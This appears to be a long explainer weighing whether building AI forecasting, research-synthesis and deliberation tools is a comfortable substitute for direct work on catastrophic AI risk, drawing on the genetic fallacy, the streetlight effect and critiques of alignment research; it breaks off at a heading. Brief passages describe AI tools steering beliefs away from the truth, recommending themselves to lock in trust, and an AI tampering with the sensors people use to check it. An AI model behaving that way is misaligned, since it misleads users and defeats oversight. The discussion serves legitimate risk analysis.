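# The charge that AI-for-reasoning work is a comfortable substitute for reducing catastrophic AI risk

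## What AI-for-reasoning work is and why safety-minded people do it

AI-for-reasoning work means building or funding AI tools that help people forecast, synthesise research, check facts, deliberate or negotiate. Many practitioners call it "AI for epistemics", after the philosophical study of knowledge. The tools look like other software that runs on large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. A pharmaceutical company might use one to review the published studies on a rare disease, and a city government might use another to gather residents' views on a proposal.

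Some of the people who build and fund these tools also want to reduce catastrophic AI risk, the risk that advanced AI causes human extinction, permanent loss of human control or harm on a comparable scale. (Much of their writing uses the broader term "existential risk", which also covers pandemics, nuclear war and anything else that could end humanity or permanently ruin its prospects.) The more obvious approach is direct risk work, which targets catastrophic AI risk itself. It is mainly technical alignment research, which tries to make AI systems reliably do what people intend, and AI governance, which covers the laws, company rules and international agreements that constrain how developers build and use AI. AI-for-reasoning work is less direct. A better forecasting tool does not make any AI system safer, but it may help decision-makers choose well what to do about AI systems.

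### Three kinds of tool

Forecasting tools estimate how likely future events are. The company Cassi AI runs one of the most accurate. *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*, which the Forecasting Research Institute published in July 2026, describes how Cassi's software works. The software splits a question into sub-questions, writes search queries for them, and filters out old or irrelevant results. A group of language models then produces forecasts, and another model examines their reasoning and chooses a final probability. ForecastBench compares AI systems with superforecasters, people with outstanding records at predicting world events. A program generates half of the questions from data series such as share prices and economic statistics, where an AI system's ability to process large amounts of data helps it. The other half come from prediction platforms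 and often concern one-off events. AI systems matched the superforecasters on the data questions in May 2026, and by July Cassi's system ranked above the superforecasters' median forecast on the platform questions too.

The institute last collected superforecasters' predictions in 2024, so it has to extrapolate how they would do today. It interprets the results as closer to parity than to a win for AI. *AI forecasting in 2026*, a review of such comparisons, reports that professional forecasters were still ahead of individual bots in August on a separate leaderboard, FutureEval. So whether AI has caught up with the best human forecasters depends on the test.

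Research-synthesis tools find studies relevant to a question and combine their findings. Elicit, sold by a company of the same name, does this for scientific literature. By March 2026 its search covered more than 138 million papers, and the company had earlier added about 545,000 clinical trials. Its most demanding feature produces systematic reviews, which follow fixed rules for selecting studies and extracting their data. The software guides the user through each stage, extracts the relevant figures and drafts a report with traceable citations. In a testimonial published by Elicit, Heather Richbourg, a scientist at the drug company Ultragenyx, described using it to get an overview of decades of rare-disease research before working through the highlighted sources herself.

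Fact-checking tools are similar, since they also check a claim against the available sources. Qureshi suggests in *Using AI to enhance societal decision making* that these tools may come to judge information more reliably and impartially than people do. Her article is a guide for 80,000 Hours, which advises people on careers that do good.

Deliberation and negotiation tools help groups reach decisions. Researchers at Stanford's Digital Economy Lab and MIT's GOV/LAB built one called DELiberationIO. It questions each participant in a Socratic dialogue so that people examine their own views during a public discussion. Washington, D.C. used it in city proceedings in July 2025, according to The Stanford Daily's *HAI's Digital Economy Lab launches deliberation platform in DC* (2025). The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Delegating Deliberation to AI Representatives* describes Habermolt, a tool that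 lets people send an AI representative to deliberate in their place. Joseph Low and Oscar Duys built it during a 2026 research fellowship.

The literature on negotiation tools mostly describes what they could do. Qureshi imagines a system that simulates thousands of hours of bargaining and tries a vast number of possible agreements before proposing one. Forethought's *AI Tools for Existential Security* (2025) adds that software could process each side's private information in confidence, and so find agreements the parties would miss because neither dares to reveal that information to the other.

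The same article recommends a third group of applications, "risk-targeted" AI systems that automate alignment research, strengthen information security or watch for dangerous pathogens. These address particular hazards and do not help people in general to reason, so they fall outside AI-for-reasoning work as defined here. But Forethought's advice about how many people should work on AI tools covers both kinds of work.

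### Who builds the tools and who pays for them

The field is small and its members know each other, but they do different jobs and draw on different money.

Elicit is the clearest commercial case. It began inside Ought, a research lab devoted to improving reasoning, and later became a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company that commits itself to a public purpose. It raised $9 million in 2023 and $22 million in 2025, the second sum to take the product beyond academia. In October 2023 the company said its two contributions to AI safety were strengthening people's epistemics and pioneering work on process supervision, which trains AI systems by checking the steps of their reasoning as well as the final answer. Its recent publications are aimed mainly at the pharmaceutical industry, and in April 2026 it reported more than 500 conversations with leading drug companies and outside advisers.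 Elicit was still adding features in September 2026 and publishing in November.

The Forecasting Research Institute, a non-profit founded in 2022, mostly studies and measures forecasting and leaves building commercial systems to companies such as Cassi. Its chief scientist is Philip Tetlock, who led the early research on how accurately people can predict world events. At its launch, the institute acknowledged that forecasting had "yet to realize its potential as a tool to inform decision-making". To close that gap, it designs forecasting methods with policymakers and non-profits and tests them in large experiments.

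Some of that effort goes into forecasting AI itself. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports a survey run in May and June 2026. Both the experts and the superforecasters thought a major AI-driven harm event was more likely than not by 2050. The institute planned to collect new predictions from superforecasters in the autumn.

The Future of Life Foundation starts and funds organisations. It is affiliated with the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the dangers of powerful technologies. The Foundation's *Researcher (General)* job advertisement describes a plan to look for gaps in the work on extreme risks, then recruit and fund people to fill them, creating about three to five new organisations a year.

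The Future of Life Foundation's main venture into reasoning tools was its *Fellowship on AI for Human Reasoning*, which ran for twelve weeks, from 14 July to 3 October 2025. It offered researchers and builders a stipend of $25,000 to $50,000 and a place in a shared office in the San Francisco Bay Area. The foundation described the programme as something between a research fellowship and a startup incubator. Fellows chose a problem, drew up a plan and built a prototype with advice from specialists, and could present the result to possible funders, including the foundation, at the end. The foundation said it might support some fellows for longer, including by helping them start an organisation.

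There is no sign of a second round. By February 2026, someone apparently writing for the organisers had replied to a reader on Forethought's newsletter that further fellowships were "currently uncertain" and that several of the 2025 projects were continuing, some with the foundation's support. But in 2026 the foundation also ran a competition for methods of building reliable, AI-assisted knowledge bases. The three test cases were the origins of COVID-19, the fear that the Large Hadron Collider might create a black hole, and whether eggs are good for you. The Future of Life Foundation's *Lab leaks, black holes, and eggs*, updated on 1 October 2026, reports more than $200,000 in awards and says the foundation is "still investing in this space". The foundation also hopes to use such tools to guide its own grants.

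Most of the arguments for the field come from Forethought, a non-profit that studies how society should handle very rapid AI progress. Its March 2025 article set out the general case. In 2026 it published more specific pieces, including designs for tools to help the public judge what is reliable and help decision-makers keep track of their strategic situation. Its *Careers* page shows that it was recruiting that summer, and it was still publishing in November, though by then on other questions about AI as well. Qureshi's guide for 80,000 Hours draws extensively on the 2025 article, so their agreement is weaker evidence than if they had worked independently. She is also more cautious than Forethought, rating the area "sometimes recommended" and favouring a smaller influx of people.

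The field has few advertised jobs. Qureshi warns that the work calls for an entrepreneurial temperament, because many people who want to do it will have to start their own project. Much of the work is outside engineering, such as finding out what officials need, designing an interface they will accept, collecting examples of past mistakes for AI systems to learn from, or writing tests that show whether a tool is improving. Other people take jobs in government agencies and try to get the tools adopted there.

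### The case for the work and the charge against it

People who dispute whether these projects are worth doing use a few terms from charity evaluation and career advice. One is "theory of change", the chain of steps by which a project's backers expect it to produce its intended effect. For a fact-checking tool, the steps might be that the tool works, officials use it, they hold fewer false beliefs about a new AI system as a result, and this leads to a safer decision about whether to release that system. If any step fails, the tool may still be useful, but it does not reduce the risk.

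Tractability is how much progress on a problem an extra unit of effort produces. Manifund, a platform for funding charitable projects, argues in *AI for Epistemics Hackathon* that language models have only recently become good and cheap enough to check every sentence of a document or go through all the news, and that a small team can now build a substantial product quickly. It takes this increased tractability as a reason to start now.

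Counterfactual impact is the difference between what happens with a piece of work and what would have happened without it. Financial traders will pay for good forecasts, so Qureshi expects companies to build some forecasting tools whether or not people worried about catastrophe help. She sees much weaker commercial demand for tools that predict things of no use to traders, or that help people reason about ethics, so a safety-minded builder can have more counterfactual impact there.

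Proponents count these tools as risk reduction because they expect the outcome of rapid AI progress to depend on high-stakes decisions that people must make quickly and in confusing conditions. Leaders may misread the situation, a problem that better forecasts and fact-checking would address. They may also read it correctly but still race one another toward dangerous systems because none of them trusts the rest to slow down, and better negotiation tools would address that. Forethought grants that the market would eventually supply many of these tools, but argues that when progress is fast, getting them even a few months sooner could put them in use before the dangers they are meant for. People can also build the tools without anyone else's agreement, whereas slowing down a dangerous technology often requires many parties to agree. The Future of Life Foundation made the strongest claim when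 it announced its fellowship, writing that AI for human reasoning "could be decisive in averting existential risk".

Not everyone who shares the worry accepts this. Effective altruism, a movement that tries to find the ways of giving and working that do the most good, supplies much of the money for work on catastrophic risk, and some of the sharpest criticism comes from inside it. *Forecasting is Way Overrated, and We Should Stop Funding It*, by a former top-ranked forecaster on the prediction market Manifold, argues that the movement became very keen on forecasting and still funds it although it has not proved very useful. Under the heading "Solution Seeking a Problem", it also objects that enthusiasts start with forecasting and ask how it might improve decisions, when they should start with a problem. The charge against AI-for-reasoning work extends this complaint from forecasting and prediction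 markets to the whole family of tools, and adds a claim about motive.

People who fear an AI catastrophe choose to work on reasoning tools because the work is tractable, pleasant and easy to measure. They would reduce the risk more if they spent their time and money elsewhere, above all on work that addresses the risk directly.

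## The argument premise by premise

As a formal argument, the charge has four premises and a conclusion:

1. People choose AI-for-reasoning work largely because it is tractable, pleasant and measurable.
2. In this field, those traits are poor guides to how much a project reduces catastrophic AI risk.
3. At the margin, the work reduces less risk than direct risk work that the same people could do.
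4. Many of those people would otherwise do that direct work.

Therefore, the field should shrink.

"At the margin" means the comparison is about the next person or dollar. A critic can accept that the first few forecasting tools were well worth building and still think the fiftieth is not. The conclusion is therefore compatible with having a smaller AI-for-reasoning field.

The conclusion depends mainly on two premises, that direct risk work reduces more risk than building reasoning tools, and that the people building the tools would otherwise do direct work. Suppose a builder would reduce more risk as an alignment researcher, and would become one if the money for tools ran out. Then cutting the money reduces risk, whatever the builder's reasons for liking the tools. The claims about motives and misleading traits support the first premise by explaining how thoughtful people could have chosen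 wrongly, which makes it easier to believe for someone who cannot check it directly.

If direct risk work would do more good, someone choosing a career has a reason to switch to it. A funder also has to consider where the staff would go, because closing a programme frees the money but does not give the funder control over the people. If they leave to write advertising software, the risk reduction from their tools is lost and they do no direct risk work in its place. The argument also does not apply to people with other aims, such as someone who builds a literature-search tool to help patients.

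### Where the premises come from

Nobody appears to have published the whole argument against the AI tools of 2025 and 2026. Its parts come from separate criticisms of forecasting, discussion platforms and alignment research, and each critic is responsible only for the part they made.

The claim about motives comes from the former top Manifold forecaster, who described forecasting, mainly on prediction markets, as an enjoyable game that gives players the illusion of improving the world's reasoning.

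*Is AI forecasting a waste of effort on the margin?* (2022) makes the comparison with direct risk work. The Future Fund, a philanthropic fund, had offered up to $1.5 million for work that substantially changed its estimates of when artificial general intelligence (AGI) would arrive and how likely it was to end in catastrophe. The essay warns that the prize could pay people to forecast who would otherwise have looked for ways to make AI safe. It suggests the danger is greatest in a young field where researchers have no authority to defer to and do best by following their own judgement about what matters, because a large reward for one narrow task could override that judgement.

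The author deliberately left out the arguments for forecasting, assuming readers knew them, and soon had doubts about the rest. In the comments, the author agreed that the details of a particular case would probably outweigh these general arguments.

Criticism of discussion platforms concerns an older hope that better places to talk would make society wiser. One commenter on *AI for societal uplift as a path to victory*, an essay in favour of using AI to improve collective reasoning, compared language models with the internet. The commenter wrote that someone who heard about the internet in 1980 would have expected it to greatly improve coordination and decision-making, but that in practice it made things both better and worse. Another complaint, from alignment research, is that convenient work on today's systems passes for work on the dangerous systems of the future.

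### What a motive can show

Even if every builder in the field chose the work because it is fun, that would not show how much risk the work reduces. To conclude from their motive that it reduces little would be to commit the genetic fallacy, which is judging an idea by its origin and ignoring the reasons for it. LibreTexts' *Genetic Fallacy* gives the example of a senator who gets the idea for new electoral boundaries from a dream. The boundaries may still be fair, and the way to find out is to examine the senator's case for them.

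The same holds for work. Two programmers might build identical fact-checking tools for the same kind of official, one out of duty despite finding the job tedious, and the other with enjoyment. The officials would get the same answers and make the same decisions, so the programmers would reduce the risk equally. An alignment researcher might hate the work, keep at it because it is important, and make no progress in three years. The researcher's unhappiness would do nothing to reduce the risk, and it might be one cause of the failure.

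The example of the programmers assumes that they build the same tool whatever their motives, but in practice motives often affect what people build. A programmer who is there for the fun may perfect a clever interface and put off the dull job of finding out what officials need. Motive then matters because it affects the tool. But a critic who notices the neglected job can point to it directly, without explaining why the programmer neglected it.

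*When Is Genetic Reasoning Not Fallacious?* (Klement 2002) explains when a belief's origin is evidence for or against it. If a belief comes from a process that usually yields true beliefs, such as good eyesight at close range in daylight, its origin is evidence for it. Wishful thinking and asking a magic eight-ball are unreliable, so a belief from either lacks that support, but its origin isn't evidence that it is false. The origin counts against a belief only if the process is "anti-reliable", meaning that it produces false beliefs much more often than true ones. Klement's examples include teenagers determined to believe the opposite of everything their parents believe, but he thinks such processes are rare.

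Some invented numbers show what this means for builders' estimates of their own impact. Suppose an outsider thinks that one in ten projects of a certain kind reduces the risk appreciably. An impartial builder would say "mine does" 80% of the time when it is true and 20% of the time when it is false. On hearing this from such a builder, the outsider should raise the probability from 10% to about 31%:

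(0.1 × 0.8) ÷ (0.1 × 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.2) ≈ 0.31

Now suppose the builder is prone to motivated reasoning, which means judging evidence to reach a conclusion one already wants. This builder says "mine does" 90% of the time when it is true and 80% of the time when it is false. Hearing those words now raises the probability only to about 11%. Learning about the bias therefore moves the outsider's estimate most of the way back to the original 10%, but gives no reason to go below it. The outsider may still think the project is probably useless, but only because most such projects are, and that belief needs separate evidence.

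How much a motive should matter also depends on the other evidence available. Eliezer Yudkowsky's *The Genetic Fallacy* (2008) uses the example of the chemist August Kekulé, who first saw the ring structure of benzene in a dream. Experiments have since confirmed the structure so thoroughly that the dream is irrelevant. Yudkowsky argues that where such evidence is missing, people do need to consider who is speaking and why. He borrows the name "genetic heuristic" for doing this correctly.

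Anyone can check a forecasting system's accuracy on ForecastBench without knowing its developers' motives. But no benchmark measures how much AI-for-reasoning work reduces the chance of an AI catastrophe. Estimates of that effect come largely from people who build, fund or argue for the tools, so it is fair to give the estimates less weight if there is reason to suspect those people's motives.

The same discount applies to others with a stake in the answer, such as an alignment researcher whose career depends on the view that alignment research matters most. The former Manifold forecaster is a more credible critic in this respect, because proof that forecasting is useful would raise their own standing. Yudkowsky also advises people to distrust accusations about where a belief came from when they already dislike the belief, and to put technical arguments ahead of guesses about personality.

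### Tractability as a reason

Proponents openly say that tractability attracts them. Forethought describes speeding up useful AI applications as more tractable than much other work on existential risk. It also thinks more people can contribute than in politics, where people compete for a few important levers. In March 2025, this was part of its case for having perhaps 30% of people in the existential-risk field focus on such applications immediately, a figure that includes work on the risk-targeted tools. *‘AI for societal uplift’ as a path to victory* adds that people can make useful progress in small steps and that much of this progress is self-reinforcing.

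Tractability and measurability are respectable reasons for choosing a task. Someone who wants to reduce a risk should, other things being equal, prefer the task where an hour of effort achieves more. A small team may be able to halve a forecasting tool's error in a few months, which makes accuracy a tractable problem, but this makes catastrophic AI risk more tractable only if the remaining steps in the theory of change also work. The charge therefore depends on its claim that tractability and measurability mislead people in this field. That would be a version of the streetlight effect, in which people search where it is easy to look instead of where they are likely to find what they want.

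Pleasantness is a weaker reason than tractability for choosing a job. It can help people persist at a job and do it well, but it is very little help in deciding which one to take.

### The comparison with direct risk work

The most sweeping version of the comparison holds that little else matters until someone solves the problem of controlling AI. One commenter took this view in a discussion of *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, a 2025 paper on the challenges that very rapid AI progress might bring. The commenter argued that most of the paper's challenges besides control assume humans will still control superintelligent AI (AI far more capable than people), which the commenter considered very unlikely. In the commenter's view, the only practical answer was an enforced global ban on building it.

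Fin Moorhouse, replying in the same discussion, agreed that people who think an AI takeover is overwhelmingly likely should concentrate on preventing it. But he argued that alignment isn't necessarily the only important thing to work on, even if failure there would undermine almost everything else, because tractability matters too. Even if everything depends on alignment, the next alignment researcher might add less than the first person to work on some neglected problem.

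*Is AI forecasting a waste of effort on the margin?* makes the comparison in more detail. In principle, a person could predict everything about the arrival of AGI and do nothing to make it safer. The author also thinks that forecasting practice does little to make people better at inventing solutions, whereas work on solutions produces information that forecasters can use. The author expects good forecasting questions to run out sooner than good research problems, but admits having no model that supports this.

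The essay also appeals to Amdahl's law, a rule from computer engineering about how much a whole system gains when one part of it improves. If a part takes up a fraction *p* of the total time and becomes *s* times faster, the whole becomes faster by a factor of

1 ÷ ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*)

If deciding what to work on took 10% of a research project's time, a tool that made those decisions instantly would speed up the project by only about 11% (1 ÷ 0.9 ≈ 1.11). On this view, better forecasts cannot help alignment research much because researchers spend most of their time on other work.

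But the law assumes that the rest of the work stays the same, and a good forecast may change it. A team that learns early that its method won't suit the next generation of AI systems might avoid two years of wasted research, far more time than it spent planning. The essay calls forecasts essential for directing research but argues that the choice between alignment strategies probably doesn't depend much on when AGI will arrive. Technical plausibility may matter more. A commenter replied that forecasts could matter a great deal to the prize's sponsor, the Future Fund, which might spend almost all its money on AI if it came to think the danger very high. The disagreement is about whether some large decision is still open and whether a forecast could plausibly change it.

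The comparison also depends on whether the two kinds of work are substitutes, meaning that more of one makes the other less necessary, or complements, meaning that more of one makes the other more valuable. For example, better forecasts would complement alignment research if they helped researchers choose problems that turned out to matter.

*AI for societal uplift as a path to victory* proposes making civilisation coherent enough not to destroy itself, instead of aiming for an aligned superintelligence, and suggests that this may deserve even higher priority than technical alignment. That treats the two approaches as substitutes, but in the comments the author calls them "likely complementary" and adds that society may need better collective judgement anyway to handle very powerful AI well.

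Complementarity alone does not answer the charge. Reasoning tools and alignment research can help each other and still compete for the same engineers and grants, just as a hospital needs both surgeons and anaesthetists but can hire too many of either. If the two were pure substitutes, it would make sense to put everything into the more promising one, but if they are complements, the best portfolio probably contains both. Critics then have to show that direct risk work is in shorter supply, and proponents have to show that reasoning tools actually help alignment research, which a forecasting tool used only by share traders does not.

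### Objections on other grounds

People also object to AI-for-reasoning work because the tools may be dangerous, and some of the clearest warnings come from proponents. Forethought's *AI for AI for epistemics* (2026) describes two main risks. In "epistemic misalignment", a powerful tool steers people's beliefs away from the truth without their noticing. This is most likely when answers are hard to check. If developers train a system for conceptual research by rewarding output that people find helpful, it may become persuasive instead of accurate. In "trust lock-in", people keep relying on an untrustworthy tool, partly because it keeps recommending itself. Forethought's *The good, the bad and the ugly* notes that people may also trust such tools too little.

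The charge could hold even if the tools are harmless or mildly useful, because it concerns what else their builders could have done. The objection that the tools are dangerous doesn't depend on those alternatives. If the tools do more harm than good, the field should shrink even if none of its members would ever do direct risk work. But the danger may also be a reason for careful people to join the field. Forethought argues that some tool will be the first to win wide trust, and it might be bad if the people most worried about misplaced trust left others to build it.

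A separate worry is that the tools speed up AI progress in general and leave less time to prepare for it. A commenter on the same article pointed out that much of research is working out what the problem is, what is known about it and what can be inferred. Methods that make AI systems better at this would also make them more capable, though the commenter doubted that the two gains would have to be equal.

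Forethought's *Appendices to AI Tools for Existential Security* (2025) replies that the effect depends on the tool. Negotiation software is peripheral to AI progress. It might speed progress up slightly by attracting investment, or slow it down by drawing talented people away from other AI work. Tools that automate research could have a larger effect, and for those Forethought would weigh the harm of any general speed-up against the benefit of having the tool sooner. The point about talent also complicates the charge, because an engineer who would otherwise have made AI systems more powerful may reduce the risk by building a negotiation tool, even if nobody uses it.

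Other critics suspect safety branding, meaning that builders talk about catastrophe to promote ordinary products. Their complaint is about honesty and who should pay. The charge that AI-for-reasoning work is a comfortable substitute for reducing catastrophic risk can be right even if every builder is sincere and works for a non-profit.

However, commercial demand affects counterfactual impact, since companies may build the same tool anyway. Forethought thinks the market may take a year or two to catch up with a project, but concedes that automation may later make the same work trivial to do.

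Some critics of alignment research describe a related problem that involves no dishonesty. A researcher fears that AI systems far more capable than today's will escape human control, so aligning those systems seems the most important thing to work on. Only today's systems are available to practise on, so the researcher tests current chatbots for dangerous behaviour, tries to provoke them into it and designs ways to monitor them. Each step is reasonable, but the companies that sell the chatbots need much the same work before releasing them, and have a commercial reason to pay for it. The research has drifted into product safety while still drawing on money and prestige meant for preventing catastrophe. Making the products safer may even add to the danger, because more people will use them and the revenue will pay for more powerful systems.

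This argument shows less than it may seem to. Work that a company would have paid for can still reduce catastrophic risk if the methods carry over to more capable systems, and independent testers may publish results that a company would have kept private. AI-for-reasoning work can also drift from its original purpose. A team may design a tool for officials who make decisions about AI, find that drug companies pay better, and build every later version for those companies.

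The possibility of drift also weakens the charge's comparison between the two fields. The comparison should be with the direct risk work a tool-builder could get, and some of those jobs may be mostly product safety. An engineer who leaves a fact-checking project to test a company's next chatbot may end up no closer to preventing a catastrophe. Whether the move would help depends on the particular project and the particular job.

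## Choosing problems because they are tractable and measurable

People can make steady, visible progress on a problem that has little to do with the one they set out to solve. This is called the streetlight effect, and Khurana (2023), in *Streetlight Effects*, lists it among the psychological biases researchers are prone to. The name comes from a joke about a drunk who loses his keys in a dark park and looks for them under a streetlight because the light is better there. The philosopher Abraham Kaplan used the joke, already old by then, in *The Conduct of Inquiry* (1964). He called the mistake "the drunkard's search" and thought it spoiled much of the research in the behavioural sciences.

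Critics suspect that people choose AI-for-reasoning work because its progress is easy to measure with accuracy scores and user numbers. Lowering the chance of catastrophe may require different work, whose results are harder to measure.

### When it makes sense to search under the lamp

The drunk may be right to start where he does. Suppose there is a 20% chance that the keys are under the lamp, where an hour's search would find them 90% of the time. There is an 80% chance that they are in the dark, where an hour's search would find them only 10% of the time. The chances of success in the first hour are:

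- under the lamp: 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.18
- in the dark: 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.08

A sober person would therefore begin under the lamp. But if that hour fails, the keys are probably not there. The chance that he has overlooked them is now 0.02 ÷ 0.82, or about 2.4%, and the chance that they are in the dark is about 97.6%. The figures for the second hour are:

- under the lamp: 0.024 × 0.9 ≈ 0.022
- in the dark: 0.976 × 0.1 ≈ 0.098

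Now he should move, and he should spend fifteen fruitless hours in the dark before another hour under the lamp is worth his while. His mistake in the joke is to stay. If he has eight hours in all, a short search under the lamp followed by a long one in the dark gives him the best chance:

| How he spends eight hours | Chance of finding the keys |
|---|---|
| All eight under the lamp | 20% |
| All eight in the dark | 46% |
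| One under the lamp, then seven in the dark | 60% |

People can choose a project the same way, by multiplying how likely the problem is to matter for catastrophic risk by how much progress an hour of work produces. Tractability misleads them only when they ignore how likely the problem is to matter.

A drunk who looks for his keys under a streetlamp because the light is better there can at least tell when he hasn't found them. People who work on catastrophic risk lack that feedback. A team that sets out to build a fact-checking tool usually has one by the end of the year, but it may not learn for ten years whether the tool reduces the risk. Until then, the team has no reason to switch to problems that are harder to solve or measure.

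### Evidence from genetics

Geneticists can check whether researchers' attention has gone where it was most needed, because they have some independent evidence of which genes matter. *Large-scale investigation of the reasons why potentially important genes are ignored* (Stoeger, Gerlach and colleagues, 2018) describes a statistical model trained to predict the number of papers on each human gene from 430 of the gene's physical, chemical and biological characteristics, such as its length and how much of its product appears in various tissues. For the 12,948 genes with complete data, the predicted and actual rankings had a correlation of 0.64, where 1 would mean perfect agreement. Fifteen of the characteristics were enough to reach 0.61, and researchers had suspected that all fifteen affected how easily a gene could be studied with older laboratory methods.

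Early choices also persisted. The 16% of genes that scientists had reported on by 1991 accounted for 49% of the literature in 2015.

The most-studied genes were around three to five times as likely as the least-studied to show signs of importance, such as a statistical link to a human trait. But they received 13 times as much attention on average, far more than the difference in importance seemed to justify. The fifteen characteristics, together with the dates when biologists first studied related genes in other organisms, also predicted spending by the US National Institutes of Health, with a correlation of 0.70. Adding 3,176 features about known links between genes and diseases raised the correlation only to 0.73, and the disease features alone gave 0.43.

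These are correlations, and some of the fifteen characteristics may reflect importance as well as convenience. For example, one of them is a gene's sensitivity to mutations, which is a sign that the gene matters. Still, the funding figures are hard to explain unless convenience plays a large role.

Newer methods can test thousands of genes at once, which should have drawn more attention to neglected ones. *Understudied genes are lost in a leaky pipeline* (Richardson, Tejedor Navarro and colleagues, 2024) examined 148 studies of gene activity. The experiments picked out 18,295 genes, but the titles and abstracts mentioned only 161 of them, and those were much better studied than the rest. Fear of being ignored would be a poor reason to leave out the less-studied genes, since papers on such genes have tended to receive more citations since 2001, although large-scale studies gain no clear advantage.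 One of the best predictors of which genes researchers highlighted was whether a shared catalogue stocked a plasmid for the gene, a ring of DNA that laboratories use to work with it. Identifying neglected genes was therefore not enough to change what researchers worked on, because they also needed the means to take the next step.

### How a decent option can crowd out a better one

*The Streetlight Effect in Data-Driven Exploration* (Hoelzemann, Manso and colleagues, 2024) shows that the streetlight effect can arise even among people who reason well. In the paper's model, several people choose among projects of unknown value over two rounds, and everyone sees the first round's results before choosing again. One numerical example has five people and five projects. Each project has a 70% chance of being worth nothing, a 10% chance of being worth 6 and a 20% chance of being worth 15.

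With no information at the start, the five people spread out and try all the projects. Their first choices are worth 3.6 each on average. In the second round they all move to the best project found, which is worth about 11 on average, so each person can expect about 14.6 in total.

Now suppose everyone knows from the start that one project is worth 6. Anyone who tries an unknown project instead gives up an average of 2.4 in the first round for a 20% chance of gaining an extra 9 in the second. That chance is worth only 1.8, so everyone takes the known project twice and earns 12. They are all worse off than if they had known nothing, because none of them considers how useful their discoveries would be to the others.

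Hoelzemann and colleagues then tried this on 180 people, who searched in groups of five for gems hidden in mountains on a screen. In some rounds, the players could see one gem before they began. When it was a ruby, the gem of medium value, the share of hidden mountains they explored fell by 38.6 percentage points. They were also 56% less likely to find a diamond in rounds that had one. Seeing a topaz, the least valuable gem, had no significant effect.

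Records of research on thousands of diseases show a similar pattern. When scientists had found a moderately promising gene for a disease before 2000, a major breakthrough afterwards was 16 percentage points less likely than when all the early leads were poor, and the average delay was 2.8 years. For example, a 1982 study linked Tangier disease, a rare cholesterol disorder, to a gene called APOA1. The link was real but moderate, and it distracted researchers from other candidates until 1999, when the gene that causes the disease was found.

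A working forecasting tool resembles the ruby in that it has some value, everyone can see it, and several funders can share the credit for it. The shared credit matters because the effect in the experiment weakened when fewer players could profit from the same mountain, and disappeared when only one could.

But there are two reasons not to apply the result directly to AI-for-reasoning work. First, the harm in the model comes from everyone crowding onto the same project, and AI-for-reasoning is a small field. A few dozen people building tools leave most other approaches open to everyone else. That would change if 30% of the existential-risk field moved into AI applications, as Forethought proposed. Second, seeing a ruby reduced the players' total earnings by only about 5%, even though they found far fewer diamonds. How bad it is to settle for the equivalent of rubies depends on whether small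 reductions in catastrophic risk add up or only a large reduction is enough.

### Measurability in charity

Effective altruists have had this argument about charity for years. GiveWell, a charity evaluator closely associated with the movement, built its reputation on recommending programmes with strong evidence, such as mosquito net distribution, which researchers had tested in randomised trials. Critics complained that this favoured whatever a trial could measure. Hauke Hillebrandt and John Halstead argued in *Growth and the Case Against Randomista Development* (2020) that economic growth has done far more for poor people than the programmes that trials typically support. Nobody can randomly assign growth policies to a hundred countries, so donors who insist on trial evidence will overlook those policies.

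Holden Karnofsky, who then ran the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, had already described another approach in *Hits-based Giving* (2016). He compared philanthropy to venture capital, in which a few enormous successes make up for many failures. The Rockefeller Foundation's support for the crop research behind the Green Revolution was one such success. He argued that a funder looking for hits should not insist on strong evidence or a high probability of success before making a grant. If one risky grant in twenty does a hundred times as much good as a dependable one, and the other nineteen do nothing, the risky grants do five times as much good on average.

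Anyone who works on catastrophic AI risk has already accepted something like this, since no trial could show beforehand that the work will prevent a catastrophe. Builders of reasoning tools can say that they too are betting on a large but uncertain success, but then they have to defend the bet by how large the success could be and how likely it is. A good benchmark score helps only by showing that the tool might work.

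Hits-based giving also makes mistakes harder to notice. A funder who expects most grants to fail learns little when one does. In the search example, a failed hour under the lamp almost rules out the keys being there, while a first failed hour in the dark lowers the chance that they are in the dark only from 97.6% to 97.3%. Someone who wrongly believes the keys are in the dark could search there for a very long time.

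### Alignment research under its own streetlight

Alignment research, which critics often hold up as the better alternative, faces the same charge. In December 2024, John Wentworth, an independent alignment researcher, published *The Field of AI Alignment*, an essay on how most AI safety researchers and activists might have come to work on easy problems instead of problems that could plausibly decide whether humanity survives. Wentworth takes it as given that they do, and links to other essays that argue for it.

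Wentworth's main explanation does not require anyone to be lazy or dishonest. He imagines two new researchers, Alice and Bob. Alice works on how to get an AI system to reveal what it knows. After a few months she understands why the problem is hard, sees that she is making no progress, and moves into governance. Bob works on debate, a method in which AI systems argue with each other to help a human judge find the truth. He gets some small but tangible results, so he carries on and funders keep paying him. It is easy to see that Bob is producing something, but very hard to measure how much his work helps humanity survive. If this happens to enough people, the field fills up with researchers like Bob. Wentworth points out that the easy problems could be the right ones, but the field would drift toward them even if they weren't.

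He also describes the thinking of one person, Carol, who realises that an AI system could tamper with the sensors people use to check on it, so researchers might need a method that doesn't rely on accurate feedback. She has no idea where to begin, flinches, and goes back to something easier. She then justifies the switch. She may say that a simplified version will bring useful marginal progress, or that her work will help with near-term AI systems, which can solve the harder problem themselves.

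One critic of the essay agreed that researchers sometimes do this but thought much of it was a justified focus on tractability. Carol's justifications include adding a simplifying assumption or starting with an easier version, which mathematicians and engineers routinely do to solve hard problems. Theorists also disagree about what the core problems of alignment are, so most of them must be at least partly wrong, and a researcher who refuses to be distracted may spend years on the wrong problem. The critic thinks this stubbornness has probably done as much damage to alignment research as the streetlight effect. The critic's remedy is to turn vague problems into well-defined ones and reward people for checking whether the solutions would still work on much more capable systems.

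Another researcher doubted that the flinching was common and thought about 90% of the alignment researchers they knew were doing work that made sense for the larger problem. They said that if Wentworth were right, he should be able to convince those researchers that their projects were doomed. Wentworth answers in the essay that a person who loses one justification will promptly find another. That may be true of some people, but it makes the theory very hard to test, because researchers would disagree with him whether they had a good defence of their work or only an excuse.

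Part of the dispute is about time. One of Wentworth's sympathisers conceded that the alignment field would eventually solve the real problems by working outward from the easy ones, but expected this to take far too long. Similarly, the order of the search in the search example matters mainly because there are only eight hours.

Wentworth's remedy also poses a problem for the charge against reasoning tools. He thinks making headway on the core problems takes roughly the ability and technical knowledge of a physics postdoc, and that typical science and engineering graduates lack these. If he is right, a typical tool-builder's chance of finding anything in the dark is far below 10% an hour, so they give up little by staying under the lamp. If they moved to alignment research, they would be more likely to do Bob's job than to solve the problem that defeated Alice.

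### Problems that decision-makers can see

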